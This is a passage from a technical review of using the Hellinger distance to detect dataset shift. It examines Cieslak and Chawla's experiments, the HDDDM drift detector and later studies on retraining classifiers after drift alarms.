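These percentages depend partly on sample size, because the baseline distance is mostly due to chance. With 30 well-filled bins, chance alone gives an H of about 0.04 for a feature in Pendigits, which has 5,497 training and 3,297 test cases, and about 0.14 for one in Oil, which has 470 and 279. The same shift therefore produces a much larger percentage increase in Pendigits. Randomly removing half the test data should also raise the distance by about 27 percent, because the sample is smaller.

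The evidence that the distance picks out the biased features is also weaker than Cieslak and Chawla suggest. They cite the negative skew of the distances across features in seven of the nine datasets under visible-feature removal, and attribute it to a few very high distances. But a few very high values produce positive skew. The Oil dataset had the clearest positive skew, and they treated it as an exception because it was small.

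### Whether accuracy followed the distance

Cieslak and Chawla used the test labels to check accuracy separately. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from the validation predictions and 100 from the test predictions, and computed the accuracy of each. They then compared the two sets of accuracies with the rank-based Friedman test. The p-values tended to fall as the bias increased. The result was clearest when they removed half the data based on a hidden feature. Test accuracy then differed from validation accuracy for all four classifiers on all nine datasets, at 85 percent confidence. Decision trees and nearest neighbours seemed less sensitive to bias than naive Bayes and support vector machines.

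Both the distance and the accuracy test responded to systematic removal. This supports the original claim only loosely, because Cieslak and Chawla never regressed accuracy on distance or reported a correlation between them. Readers can't calculate either one from the published results, because the paper reports the accuracy results only as ranges and averages of p-values across the nine datasets.

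The Friedman test also detects differences in accuracy in either direction. Removing cases that a classifier often gets wrong raises its accuracy, and that increase would also register as a difference. The 85 percent confidence level is also looser than the usual 95 percent.

Bootstrapping makes the test even more likely to find a significant difference. Each bootstrap sample varies around the accuracy of the set it comes from, so a chance gap between the validation and test sets reappears in most of the 100 comparisons. If the test treats the comparisons as independent, a rough calculation suggests that it would find a significant difference between two samples from the same population about 80 percent of the time. The contrast between random and systematic removal is therefore more informative than any single p-value.

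The distance was largest for visible-feature removal, but the clearest change in accuracy came with hidden-feature removal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results followed the same order as the distances. In every dataset, the share of failing features was at least as high for visible-feature removal as for hidden-feature removal.

Hidden-feature removal scores lower because its average omits the most strongly shifted feature, not because the shift is milder. Both methods delete the same cases, but hidden-feature removal also marks the feature used for the removal as "Unknown", so a monitor cannot compare it. In Phoneme, removing a quarter of the data by a visible feature made an average of 2.6 of the five features fail, or 52 percent. Leaving out the feature used for the removal gives 1.6 of four, or 40 percent, which is the published figure for hidden-feature removal. The same subtraction reproduces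 the published figures for Page, Pendigits and Satimage.

The missing feature, however, can harm the classifier more than deleting cases can. Deleting cases does not change the classifier's predictions for the cases that remain. If it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and half the cases are deleted, it can make at most 100 mistakes in the remaining 500, so its error rate can fall to zero or rise from 10 percent to at most 20 percent. But when a feature becomes "Unknown", the classifier may change its prediction for any remaining case, so this limit no longer applies. Cieslak and Chawla always deleted cases when they hid a feature, so their results do not separate the two effects. An operator could detect this fault by counting missing values, without computing any distance.

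Visible-feature removal is a cleaner test of the distance, and it also shows that the distance does not depend on where the classifier makes its mistakes. Deleting the half of the cases with the highest values of a feature doubles the share of every value that remains. With fine bins, 1 − H² is then √½, so H is 0.54 for that feature, whichever one is chosen. The average H over all features is higher when the chosen feature is closely related to the others, but the change in accuracy depends on how many of the classifier's mistakes were among the deleted cases. For a classifier with 10 percent error, this kind of removal can raise the error to at most 20 percent, while Weber and colleagues' bound allows up to 80 percent at a joint distance of 0.54.

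### The 30 percent rule and later evidence

Cieslak and Chawla suggested that an operator should usually presume bias once about 30 percent of features fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In their own data, more than 30 percent failed in 30 of the 36 combinations of dataset, systematic removal method and amount removed. The exceptions were all four combinations for E-State and the two for Oil in which they removed a quarter of the data. They found that accuracy changed on every dataset when they removed half the data by a hidden feature, but only 13.6 percent of E-State's features failed in that setting, so an operator relying on the rule would have missed the change.

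Later studies applied the same kind of count to data that had changed naturally. In *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025) examined models that predict failures of hard disks and of computing jobs at Google and Alibaba. In all three datasets, the share of features that failed the test correlated only weakly with whether the error rate had changed significantly between consecutive periods. Fewer features had shifted in some periods with a changed error rate than in periods with a stable one. However, the Alibaba data contained only one stable period.

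Many features can also shift without a detectable loss of performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud data with 376 features through four later windows. In each window, between 54 and 70 percent of the features had shifted, well above the 30 percent rule, but performance did not drop significantly.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports the share of shifted features and the change in accuracy for eight tasks on business data. In five tasks, half of the features had shifted between training and test data, and test accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below validation accuracy to 11.9 points above it. In the other three, 86 percent had shifted, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points in one but rose by 13.1 and 63.4 points in the others. In these tasks, the share of shifted features did not predict even whether accuracy would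 rise or fall. Accuracy can rise when the new data contain more cases from the most common classes.

### What the original procedure used the distance for

Cieslak and Chawla used the Hellinger distance for a narrower purpose than many later monitors do. They advised operators to test the predicted probabilities first and to carry on as usual if these had not changed significantly. Operators would examine the features only after a change, to find which ones had shifted. Chawla's 2009 slides, *Learning to Knowledge Discovery to Action in Distribution Sensitive Scenarios*, kept this order, labelling the test of outputs "Detecting a Fracture" and the feature tests "Isolating Change". The 2007 paper also warned against using any measure in isolation.

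One reason to test the outputs first is that a shift in a feature the classifier ignores doesn't change its predicted probabilities, so it raises no alarm. Cieslak and Chawla also found the Kruskal–Wallis p-values "quite correlated" with the Friedman p-values for accuracy, though they gave no coefficient and made no such comparison for the Hellinger distance. But a test of the outputs, like a feature distance, can miss concept shift.

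Cieslak and Chawla (2009), in *A framework for monitoring classifiers' performance*, extended the experiments beyond biased samples to shifting class priors, which is label shift, and to what they called "covariate shift". However, the definition of covariate shift that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote from the article describes concept shift.

*Model Monitor (M2)* (Raeder and Chawla, 2009) presented free software based on this work. The program shows a histogram and a Hellinger distance for each feature, and highlights the distance if the feature fails the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Users can also add artificial shifts to labelled test data, such as noise, a changed mean or different class proportions. They can make a shift steadily more severe and plot the classifier's performance at each step. The plot shows how much accuracy the classifier loses under a shift they expect, so its usefulness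 depends on how well they predict what will change.

Raeder and Chawla summarized the 2007 result by saying that systematic shifts tend to cause significant changes in the Hellinger distance. They did not say that larger distances correspond to larger losses of accuracy. The Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method, which grew out of this work, nevertheless uses the distance itself to trigger an alarm.

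## The Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method and its rotating checkerboard

Cieslak and Chawla compared one training set with one test set. Ditzler and Polikar, in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments* (2011), extended the idea to data that arrive in batches, such as a lender's weekly applications. Their Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method (HDDDM) raises an alarm when the distance between the newest batch and a reference changes by an unusual amount from one batch to the next. They describe the method as based on features alone, but in the experiment that supports it best, they computed the distances separately for each class, which requires labels.

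### From batches to an alarm

The first batch is the initial reference. For each later batch, numbered t, the method has five steps:

1. Build a histogram of every feature for the new batch and another for the reference. Each has about √N bins, where N is the number of points in the new batch, so a batch of 1,000 points gives 31 bins.
2. Compute the Hellinger distance for each feature and average over the features. Call the result δ(t).
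3. Subtract the previous batch's distance to get the change, ε(t) = δ(t) − δ(t − 1).
4. Take the sizes of the earlier changes since the last alarm, ignoring their signs, and compute their mean m and standard deviation s. The threshold is β(t) = m + γs, where the operator chooses γ.
5. If the size of ε(t) exceeds β(t), raise an alarm and make the new batch the whole reference. Otherwise, add the new batch to the reference.

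A larger γ gives fewer alarms. The threshold adapts to the data, so the operator does not have to guess which distance is too large. Using changes in distance also removes most of the baseline distance that arises by chance. When Ditzler and Polikar drew all batches from the same distribution, the distance stayed above zero but nearly constant.

A second version of the threshold replaces γ with a t-statistic: β(t) = m + t·s/√n, where n is roughly the number of earlier changes and t comes from Student's t-distribution at a chosen significance level. At the 5 percent level, the added term is about half a standard deviation after 16 changes. It keeps shrinking as n grows, so over a long period without drift the threshold approaches the mean size of the earlier changes. If chance changes follow a bell curve around zero, about four in ten are larger in size than this mean.

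The paper gives the maximum distance as 1, but its formula omits the factor ½, so the maximum is √2. This error does not affect the alarms, because the missing factor would scale the changes and the threshold equally.

### Six batches by hand

Suppose the lender receives 100 applications a week and monitors only the device, which needs two bins rather than ten. The table uses γ = 1 and distances on the scale from 0 to 1.

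| Batch | Phone applicants | Phone share in reference | Distance | Size of change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 54 | 50% | 0.028 | – | – |
| 3 | 46 | 52% | 0.042 | 0.014 | – |
| 4 | 55 | 50% | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 48 | 51% | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 80 | 51% | 0.222 | 0.199 | 0.014 |

The method can first test for drift at batch 4, because the threshold is calculated from at least one earlier change in distance. The changes at batches 4 and 5 stay below the threshold. At batch 6 the distance increases by 0.199, about fourteen times the threshold, so the method raises an alarm and makes batch 6 the new reference.

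Suppose instead that the phone share rises slowly, with 52 phone applicants in batch 6 and two more in each later batch, up to 80 in batch 20. The distance from the growing reference reaches 0.147, but it never changes by more than 0.013 from one batch to the next. Every change stays below the threshold, which falls gradually from 0.014 to 0.012. With the error rates of the earlier phone example, the classifier loses about six percentage points of accuracy, and the method raises no alarm.

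The method misses this drift for two reasons. The average of earlier changes includes the steady ones, so further changes of the same size don't exceed the threshold. The reference also includes the drifted batches, so its phone share has risen to 61 percent by batch 20.

A threshold on the distance itself would catch such a drift. *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2021) used one in its version of HDDDM, set at the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances. If the lender fixed such a threshold from the distances in the first five batches, the distance would cross it during the slow drift at batch 9, when the phone share was 58 percent. Results published under the name HDDDM can therefore come from algorithms that respond differently to the same drift.

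### Seven datasets and a naive Bayes classifier

Ditzler and Polikar tested the method on seven datasets, four of them artificial. The other three contained electricity prices, about 50 years of daily weather records from an air force base in Nebraska, and 13,065 telescope records. The task for the weather data was to predict rain from eight features. The telescope data originally had little or no drift, so Ditzler and Polikar sorted it by one feature to create some.

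For each dataset, two naive Bayes classifiers were trained on the first batch. The control classifier was updated with every new batch, whether or not HDDDM raised an alarm. The other was updated the same way until HDDDM raised an alarm, and was then retrained on the newest batch alone. Both classifiers learned from the true labels of every batch.

The error curves show that the control classifier typically made more mistakes than the classifiers that HDDDM reset. Ditzler and Polikar conclude that resetting a classifier after an alarm can improve its performance, and they call the results preliminary. They give no average errors or significance tests for these comparisons.

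The curves also do not show whether a larger distance goes with a larger error, and the paper neither reports a correlation between the two nor plots one against the other. The comparison with the control classifier measures the benefit of forgetting old data. The control averages over everything since the first batch, so after a real change it keeps learning from contradictory examples. Resetting it every 20 batches, or at random times, might have helped as well. The paper does not test this, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the timing of the alarms.

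Naive Bayes is also a poor choice for one of the main test cases, a rotating checkerboard, because the label depends on the combination of the two coordinates, which naive Bayes does not model. *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments* (Elwell and Polikar, 2011) used the same kind of data with only 25 training points per step. A naive Bayes classifier trained on the latest batch was 54 to 57 percent accurate, barely better than guessing between two classes, while a support vector machine reached 77 to 80 percent.

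### The rotating checkerboard

Each point in this dataset has two features, its horizontal and vertical positions in a square window. Its label is the colour of the checkerboard square beneath it. The board rotates under the window while the points still cover the window evenly.

In the version with abrupt changes, which runs for 300 time steps, the board turns by 0.449 radians (about 26 degrees) roughly every 20 steps and stays still in between. The 14 turns add up to one full rotation. Because the times of the turns are known, Ditzler and Polikar could score the alarms directly, which they could not do for the other datasets. The table gives averages over ten trials. Sensitivity is the share of real changes that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of steps without a change that set off no alarm.

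| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, first class | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Specificity, first class | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity, second class | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Specificity, second class | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Specificity, labels removed | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

With γ = 1, the method detected nearly every rotation in the first class. A specificity of 0.98 means about six false alarms over the 286 steps without a change, alongside 14 real changes. Ditzler and Polikar counted a change whenever either class set off an alarm. This rule can catch rotations that go undetected in one class, but it can also nearly double the number of false alarms, a drawback they acknowledge.

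The first four rows depend on labels, because computing a distance within a class requires knowing which points belong to it. The points of one class lie only on squares of one colour, so their distribution changes when the board turns. The two classes together always fill the window evenly, so without labels HDDDM has no change in distribution to detect.

The last row therefore gives no sensitivity, only specificity, which is how often the method raised no alarm when the features had not changed. At γ = 1 it raised an alarm on 13 percent of steps, or about 39 times in 300 steps, and none of these alarms reflected a change in the features. The t-statistic version had a specificity of 0.82 or 0.85, depending on the significance level. Such rates follow from the rule itself. If chance changes follow a bell curve around zero, about 16 percent of them are larger than the mean size plus one standard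 deviation.

By that calculation, the specificity of 0.98 within each class is surprisingly high. The published formula may explain this, because its sum of earlier changes starts at the step of the last alarm and so includes the jump that triggered that alarm. After a real turn, this large value would keep the threshold high and suppress false alarms. This value could also explain why the method missed about 40 percent of the turns at γ = 2.

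The checkerboard is an extreme case of concept shift without any change in the features. Elwell and Polikar point out that the colours swap after each quarter-turn. A classifier that had learned the original board perfectly would then misclassify almost every point.

Later work nevertheless often presents HDDDM as a label-free method. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) calls it a "widely applicable unlabeled approach", but adds that methods of this kind are unsuitable when only the relationship between features and labels changes. Helfstein Rocha and Braghetto (2026), in *Evaluating Data Drift Detection and Its Effects on Machine Learning System Performance*, ran HDDDM without labels on a stream with three such changes, and its alarms did not coincide with those changes.

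### The circling Gaussians

In another artificial dataset, the feature distance can even fall while a classifier gets worse. The dataset has two features and two classes, and each class is a round cloud of points with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution along each axis. The centres of the clouds sit on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1 and travel around it once every 200 time steps. Ditzler and Polikar plotted the distance between the first batch and each later one, both within each class and for all the data together.

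After 100 steps the clouds have exchanged places, so the points as a whole have the same distribution as at the start, but with the labels swapped. The distance computed on all the data therefore returns to its minimum every 100 steps, while the distance computed on a single class does so only every 200.

The equations for the clouds also give the accuracy of a classifier trained at the start and never updated. Each cloud has a variance of 0.5 along each axis, and the best boundary at the start is the line halfway between the centres. The table gives the expected values for the two underlying distributions, without sampling noise.

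| Time step | Accuracy of the original classifier | Distance within one class | Distance for all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 150 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 92% | 0 | 0 |

Between steps 50 and 100, accuracy falls from 50 to 8 percent while the distance for all the data falls from 0.32 to zero. An operator comparing new batches with the original training data, without labels, would conclude at step 100 that conditions had returned to normal.

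Even the distance within one class dips at step 100, when the cloud is farthest from where it began. Ditzler and Polikar note this dip in their plot. The dip occurs because the method averages the distances of the individual features. At step 50 the cloud has moved by 1 along both axes, which gives a distance of 0.47 for each feature. At step 100 it has moved by 2 along one axis and is back where it started on the other, so the distances are 0.80 and 0, and their average is 0.40. A joint distance over both features would have risen from 0.63 to 0.80.

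### A later software version

Menelaus, a Python library of drift detectors, includes a version of HDDDM with two documented differences from the original. It stores the distance and its latest change for every feature, so a user can find which feature set off an alarm. It can also raise an alarm sooner after the start or a reset. The original must wait until the third batch, because it needs earlier changes in distance to set the threshold.

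By default, Menelaus can raise an alarm on the first batch. It splits the reference data in half and treats one half as an earlier batch. It then draws repeated random samples from the reference data and uses the differences between their distances to set a first threshold. The default threshold is the t-statistic version at the 5 percent level.

Menelaus also sets the number of bins from the size of the reference, so the number increases as the reference grows, whereas the original used the size of the new batch. With batches of 1,000 points, chance alone gives a distance of about 0.09 at first under either rule. Once the reference holds ten batches, the approximation from the first section gives about 0.12 for Menelaus and 0.06 for the original. On stable data, the distance can therefore rise slowly in Menelaus and fall slowly in the original. Menelaus also keeps the full reference data,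 while Ditzler and Polikar kept only histograms because they assumed that old data would no longer be available.

Menelaus' *Data Drift Detector Examples* runs HDDDM on artificial yearly data with five deliberate changes, using settings that its developers did not tune. The method detected changes in the mean or variance of features in 2009, 2012 and 2021. It also raised an alarm in 2010, probably because the data had returned to normal after the 2009 change. It did not detect a lasting change that began in 2018 until 2019. Because the method compares features one at a time, it missed the 2015 change, in which the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.5.

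None of these runs used labels. Menelaus accepts true labels in its update function but ignores them when it computes the distance. To repeat the checkerboard result, a user would have to split every batch by true class and run a separate detector on each class. With those labels, the user could also count the classifier's mistakes directly.

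## Using the distance to decide when to retrain

Retraining a classifier requires new labels, computing time and another round of checks before deployment. An operator who retrains only after a Hellinger alarm hopes to do this work only when accuracy is falling. This fails if many alarms follow changes that don't reduce accuracy. It also has no advantage if retraining equally often on fixed dates would have kept accuracy just as high.

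### Buying labels after an alarm

An operator without labels can respond to an alarm by collecting some. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this approach in their 2017 paper *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*. After an alarm, their system requests the true labels of the next 150 to 2,500 points, depending on the dataset, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. It retrains the classifier on those points only if accuracy has fallen by more than two standard deviations. A false alarm therefore wastes labels but doesn't cause needless retraining. The approach suits a spam filter, whose operator can pay people to read e-mails, better than a lender who must wait a year for each outcome.

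Sethi and Kantardzic compared HDDDM with their own detector, which monitors the region where the classifier is uncertain. For a support vector machine, this region is the margin, the strip on either side of the class boundary. For classifiers without a margin, they trained 20 decision trees on random halves of the features and counted a point as uncertain when the trees disagreed strongly about it. The detector raises an alarm when the share of new points in the uncertain region is more than two standard deviations above or below its usual level. They also used two standard deviations for HDDDM, but applied the threshold to the distance itself rather than to its change between batches.

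The controlled tests used six public datasets and exchanged values among a quarter of the features halfway through each one. A classifier that was never retrained lost 9 to 40 percentage points of accuracy when these were the features most informative about the class, but its accuracy changed by less than two points when they were the least informative. The detectors also ran on four security streams: two of e-mails, one of web pages and one of network traffic. The table gives the total number of alarms and the average accuracies.

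| | No retraining | Errors counted with all labels | Uncertain region (support vector machine) | HDDDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative features changed: alarms (false) | 0 | 6 (0) | 7 (1) | 12 (6) |
| Informative features changed: mean accuracy | 77% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Uninformative features changed: alarms (all false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Security streams: alarms (false) | 0 | 5 (0) | 6 (2) | 12 (7) |
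| Security streams: mean accuracy | 73% | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Security streams: share of points labelled | 0% | 100% | 11% | 19% |

HDDDM detected all six harmful changes and kept accuracy as high as the other label-free detector did. But it raised twelve alarms when the changes were harmful and twelve when they were harmless, so the number of alarms did not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

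On the security streams, HDDDM used more labels than the other detector and had lower average accuracy. Most of the accuracy gap comes from one spam stream, where each detector raised two alarms, one of them false. HDDDM's useful alarm came later, and its accuracy over the stream was 80.7 percent, compared with 87.3 percent for the other detector. HDDDM did better on the phishing pages, where its four alarms led to two retrainings and an accuracy of 92.8 percent, almost equal to the 92.9 percent with all labels. The other detector retrained once and reached 91.7 percent.

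Watching the uncertain region can distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift, but it can miss drastic shifts. In an artificial example with two features, Sethi and Kantardzic moved the points by the same amount either towards the boundary or away from it. The Hellinger distance was 0.58 both times, but the error and the share of uncertain points rose only when the points moved towards the boundary. When all features shifted drastically, the error rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of uncertain points hardly changed because the classifier was confidently wrong. The Hellinger distance was 0.69, so HDDDM would have had a large change to detect. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such shifts rare in practice.

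In 2021, Castellani and colleagues ran HDDDM, which uses the Hellinger distance, on the raw inputs of a neural network and also on its internal representation, three numbers that the network computes from the features before it assigns a class. A feature that the network does not use should hardly affect these numbers. On a wine dataset, disturbing the least informative quarter of the features left accuracy at 100 percent, but HDDDM on the raw inputs raised an alarm in all ten runs. On the internal representation, it correctly raised no alarm in five or seven of ten runs after an abrupt change, depending on how they had trained the network, and in three or four after a gradual one.

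HDDDM was less sensitive to some harmful changes when it monitored the internal representation instead of the raw inputs. On phishing data, a gradual change in the most informative features lowered accuracy from 95 to 89 percent. HDDDM detected this change in eight of ten runs on the raw inputs, but in only two or three on the internal representation. After an abrupt change in the same features, it needed about 14 data points to raise an alarm on the raw inputs and more than 110 on the internal representation.

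### Resetting the classifier after every alarm

Many studies retrain after every alarm without first checking it against labels. *An Empirical Analysis of Data Drift Detection Techniques in Machine Learning Systems* (Helfstein and Braghetto, 2024) did this on 16 streams with three detectors: HDDDM, a version of HDDDM that replaces the Hellinger distance with Jensen–Shannon divergence, and one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Ten streams came from a sensor that records insects in flight at changing temperatures. The other six were the electricity and telescope data that Ditzler and Polikar had used, and four artificial streams.

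As in Ditzler and Polikar's experiment, one naive Bayes classifier was retrained from scratch on the newest batch after each alarm, while a second learned from every batch without being reset. A later journal article by Helfstein Rocha and Braghetto describes the second classifier as never retrained, although the published algorithm updates it with each batch. Neither paper therefore shows how a classifier would perform if it stopped learning after the first batch.

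The table shows F1 scores for five of the streams, using batches of 1,000 points, with the number of resets in brackets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall, which is the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds.

| Stream | Batches | No resets | HDDDM | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 45 | 0.452 | 0.481 (5) | 0.559 (45) |
| Telescope | 19 | 0.518 | 0.907 (3) | 0.964 (19) |
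| Insects, incremental changes | 57 | 0.500 | 0.500 (1) | 0.581 (15) |
| Insects, abrupt changes | 79 | 0.458 | 0.464 (19) | 0.522 (43) |
| STAGGER (artificial) | 50 | 0.576 | 0.864 (12) | 0.576 (0) |

Across all 16 streams at this batch size, HDDDM's resets raised F1 in 14 and left it unchanged in two. They improved AUC less consistently, raising it in eight streams and lowering it in seven. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. In one insect stream with incremental and gradual changes, F1 rose from 0.325 to 0.517 while AUC fell from 0.473 to 0.354.

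With larger batches, resetting sometimes clearly lowered F1. On the insect data with abrupt changes, using 2,500 points per batch, six HDDDM resets lowered F1 from 0.424 to 0.288, and 27 Kolmogorov–Smirnov resets lowered it to 0.374.

The Jensen–Shannon version usually reset the classifier as often as HDDDM and scored about the same, as expected, since the two measures are closely related for small changes. But missing a single alarm could lower F1 substantially. On the telescope data with the largest batches, HDDDM reset the classifier twice and reached an F1 of 0.849, while the Jensen–Shannon version reset it once and reached 0.660.

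Helfstein and Braghetto did not test retraining at fixed intervals, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector came close to this on two streams. It raised an alarm on every batch of the electricity and telescope data, so it retrained the classifier at regular intervals. With batches of 1,000, this gave a higher F1 and AUC than HDDDM's resets on both streams. With batches of 2,500, HDDDM's two resets on the telescope data did exactly as well as resetting on all seven batches, so HDDDM avoided five retrainings without losing accuracy.

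Over the 16 streams, in about 2,400 batches of 1,000 points, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector reset the classifier 494 times and HDDDM reset it 245 times. Resetting more often gave a higher F1 in 11 streams and a lower F1 in four. Frequent resets may produce a classifier that fits the latest batch too closely, according to the paper. But the classifier is tested on each batch before being trained on it, so such overfitting would lower F1 rather than raise it.

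The journal article added streams in which the features change at known times. HDDDM flagged half or fewer of the drifted batches in seven of eight settings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector flagged at least half in all eight, but raised more false alarms in most of them. It also had the best F1 and AUC, averaged over all streams and batch sizes. Helfstein Rocha and Braghetto ran no significance tests and used only naive Bayes classifiers.

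### Whether the timing of the alarms matters

In the table, HDDDM's twelve resets raised F1 on STAGGER from 0.576 to 0.864, although its alarms could not have detected the drift. Each object in that stream has a size, a shape and a colour, and a rule such as "small and red" determines its label. The rule changes twice, but the features keep the same distribution, so every HDDDM alarm was a response to chance differences between batches. The resets still helped because each one discarded what the classifier had learned from examples that followed an outdated rule. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector correctly found no change in the features, and its classifier did not improve.

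Retraining on fresh data can help at any time. Suppose a spam filter is right 90 percent of the time in the month after retraining and then loses one percentage point a month as spammers change their wording. Over a year without retraining, its average accuracy is 84.5 percent. Three evenly spaced retrainings raise the average to 89 percent, and three in randomly chosen months raise it to 88.4 percent on average. A detector that raised three alarms at random would therefore appear to improve accuracy by almost four points compared with never retraining.

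No detector could beat 89 percent with three retrainings in this example, because even spacing is the best schedule for a steady decline. Timing matters more when accuracy drops all at once. If the filter stays at 90 percent for six months and then drops to 80, retraining once at the moment of the drop keeps the average at 90 percent, while retraining once in a random month gives 86.6 percent.

Researchers commonly judge a new drift detector by replacing the classifier at every alarm and measuring accuracy. Bifet objected to this test in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), showing that a procedure that detects no change at all can also raise accuracy. Bifet attributed this to temporal dependence, the tendency of neighbouring cases in a stream to have similar labels. For instance, if electricity prices rose in the last half-hour, they may well rise in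 the next. A classifier just trained on the latest cases benefits from this pattern whether or not the data has drifted.

The objection affects most tests on real data, because researchers seldom know when real streams changed. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) compared seven label-free detectors on eleven real streams in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*. They did not include HDDDM because their literature search began with 2012. To score alarms directly, they needed known change points with stable periods between them, which only one stream had. For the other streams they relied on a classifier's accuracy, but warned that this favours detectors that raise alarms often. They cite Bifet's finding that replacing the classifier each time a fixed number of points has arrived outperforms sophisticated detectors.

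To correct for this, Lukats and colleagues also used "lift-per-drift", the gain in accuracy divided by the number of alarms. In a similar calculation with the F1 scores above, HDDDM does better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector, gaining 0.006 per reset against 0.002 on the electricity data, and 0.130 against 0.023 on the telescope data. But the first few resets often bring most of the benefit, so the measure gives higher scores to detectors that raise few alarms, even badly timed ones. Lukats and colleagues report problems with this measure too.

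A fairer test would compare retraining at the detector's alarms with retraining the same number of times, on batches of the same size, at evenly spaced times and at many sets of random times. If the detector's schedule gave higher accuracy than, say, 95 percent of the random ones, its timing would have helped. Neither Sethi and Kantardzic nor Helfstein and Braghetto ran this comparison for HDDDM.

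*The Window Dilemma* (2026) found that traditional batch learning often performed better than methods that adapt to drift, and it questions the purpose of drift detectors in classifying streams.

### Checking alarms against known changes and measured errors

A more direct test checks whether alarms coincide with a real change, without any retraining. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) did this on streams with known change points in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* One of the seven distances they tested, the Bhattacharyya distance, equals −ln(1 − H²), where H is the Hellinger distance, so it rises whenever H does. They did not test the Hellinger distance itself, but it should have given the same alarms, because their detector set its threshold by resampling the reference data.

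The Bhattacharyya version detected the known change at once in both the electricity-price and flight-delay data, but it had also flagged every earlier batch. Five of the other six distances did the same with this detector. The flight data had only two earlier batches, a Wednesday and a Thursday, so the 100 percent false-alarm rate there represents just two alarms. ADWIN, a detector that uses labels to monitor errors, found the electricity change without any false alarms. In the flight data, it also flagged one or both of the earlier days, depending on the classifier.

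Results on artificial data depended heavily on the class proportions. In a stream called SEA, the Bhattacharyya version detected an abrupt change in all ten runs when the two classes were equally common, but missed it in nine of ten when one class was twice as common as the other. The way the stream is generated may explain this. SEA normally draws its features from a fixed distribution and changes only the labelling rule. If the generator discards points to keep the classes equal, a new rule also changes which points remain, so the feature distribution changes and a feature distance can detect it.

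In their 2025 study of failure-prediction models, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that the share of shifted features was a weak guide to changes in the error rate. They also tested full detectors, applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to all features, to a few combinations of features that capture most of the variation, and to the features that mattered most to the model. They left out distances such as Hellinger because these need a separate threshold for each dataset.

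The table shows the results for the detector that used the most important features. The AUC columns come from a second experiment, in which alarms triggered retraining.

| | Hard disks | Google jobs | Alibaba jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with an alarm, error changed | 5% | 82% | 33% |
| Periods with an alarm, error stable | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| AUC, never retrained | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| AUC, retrained after alarms | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
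| AUC, retrained every period | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Retrainings after alarms, as a share of periodic ones | 78% | 89% | 35% |

On all three datasets, this detector raised alarms more often when the error was stable than when it had changed, though Alibaba had only one stable period. Of the nine combinations of detector and dataset, only the test on all features of the Google data did better than random alarms would have. It raised alarms in 94 percent of the changed periods and 90 percent of the stable ones. The paper's table appears to swap the labels of its two detection rates, so the figures here follow its text. The comparison with random alarms is the same whichever labels are correct.

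Retraining after these alarms still recovered most of the benefit of periodic retraining. This is unsurprising for the hard disks and the Google jobs, where the alarms led to retraining in most periods. The hard-disk alarms were more frequent than in the first experiment, and Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues note that a detector's accuracy on small batches did not carry over to the retraining test.

On the Alibaba data, retraining every period raised AUC by 0.04, while the model gained 0.03 with about a third of the retrainings and labels. The test on all features raised no alarm, and its model stayed at an AUC of 0.58. The study concludes that label-free detectors can indicate when to retrain. But it compared them only with retraining every period and never retraining, so the Alibaba result could as easily reflect the value of occasional fresh data as that of the alarms. Retraining in a random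 third of the periods would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

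## Plankton images from a Swiss lake

The clearest case for the Hellinger distance as a guide to accuracy comes from photographs of plankton, the small organisms that drift in water. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024 preprint, later published in *Limnology and Oceanography: Methods*), Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on days whose images were further from the training images. Their main result depends on labels, and the label-free version worked less well.

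### Ten days at one camera

An underwater camera in Greifensee, a lake near Zurich, photographs plankton so that ecologists can count each kind. Chen and colleagues developed their classifiers on 29,499 labelled images in 35 classes. Most classes are organisms such as water fleas and algae, and others include dirt, shed skins and "unknown". Experts also labelled about 1,000 images from each of ten further days. The camera and the site were the same throughout.

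A MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, was 92 percent accurate on test images from the original collection and 77 percent accurate on images from the ten days. Cropped and blurred images were about equally common in both sets, so poor photographs did not explain the drop in accuracy.

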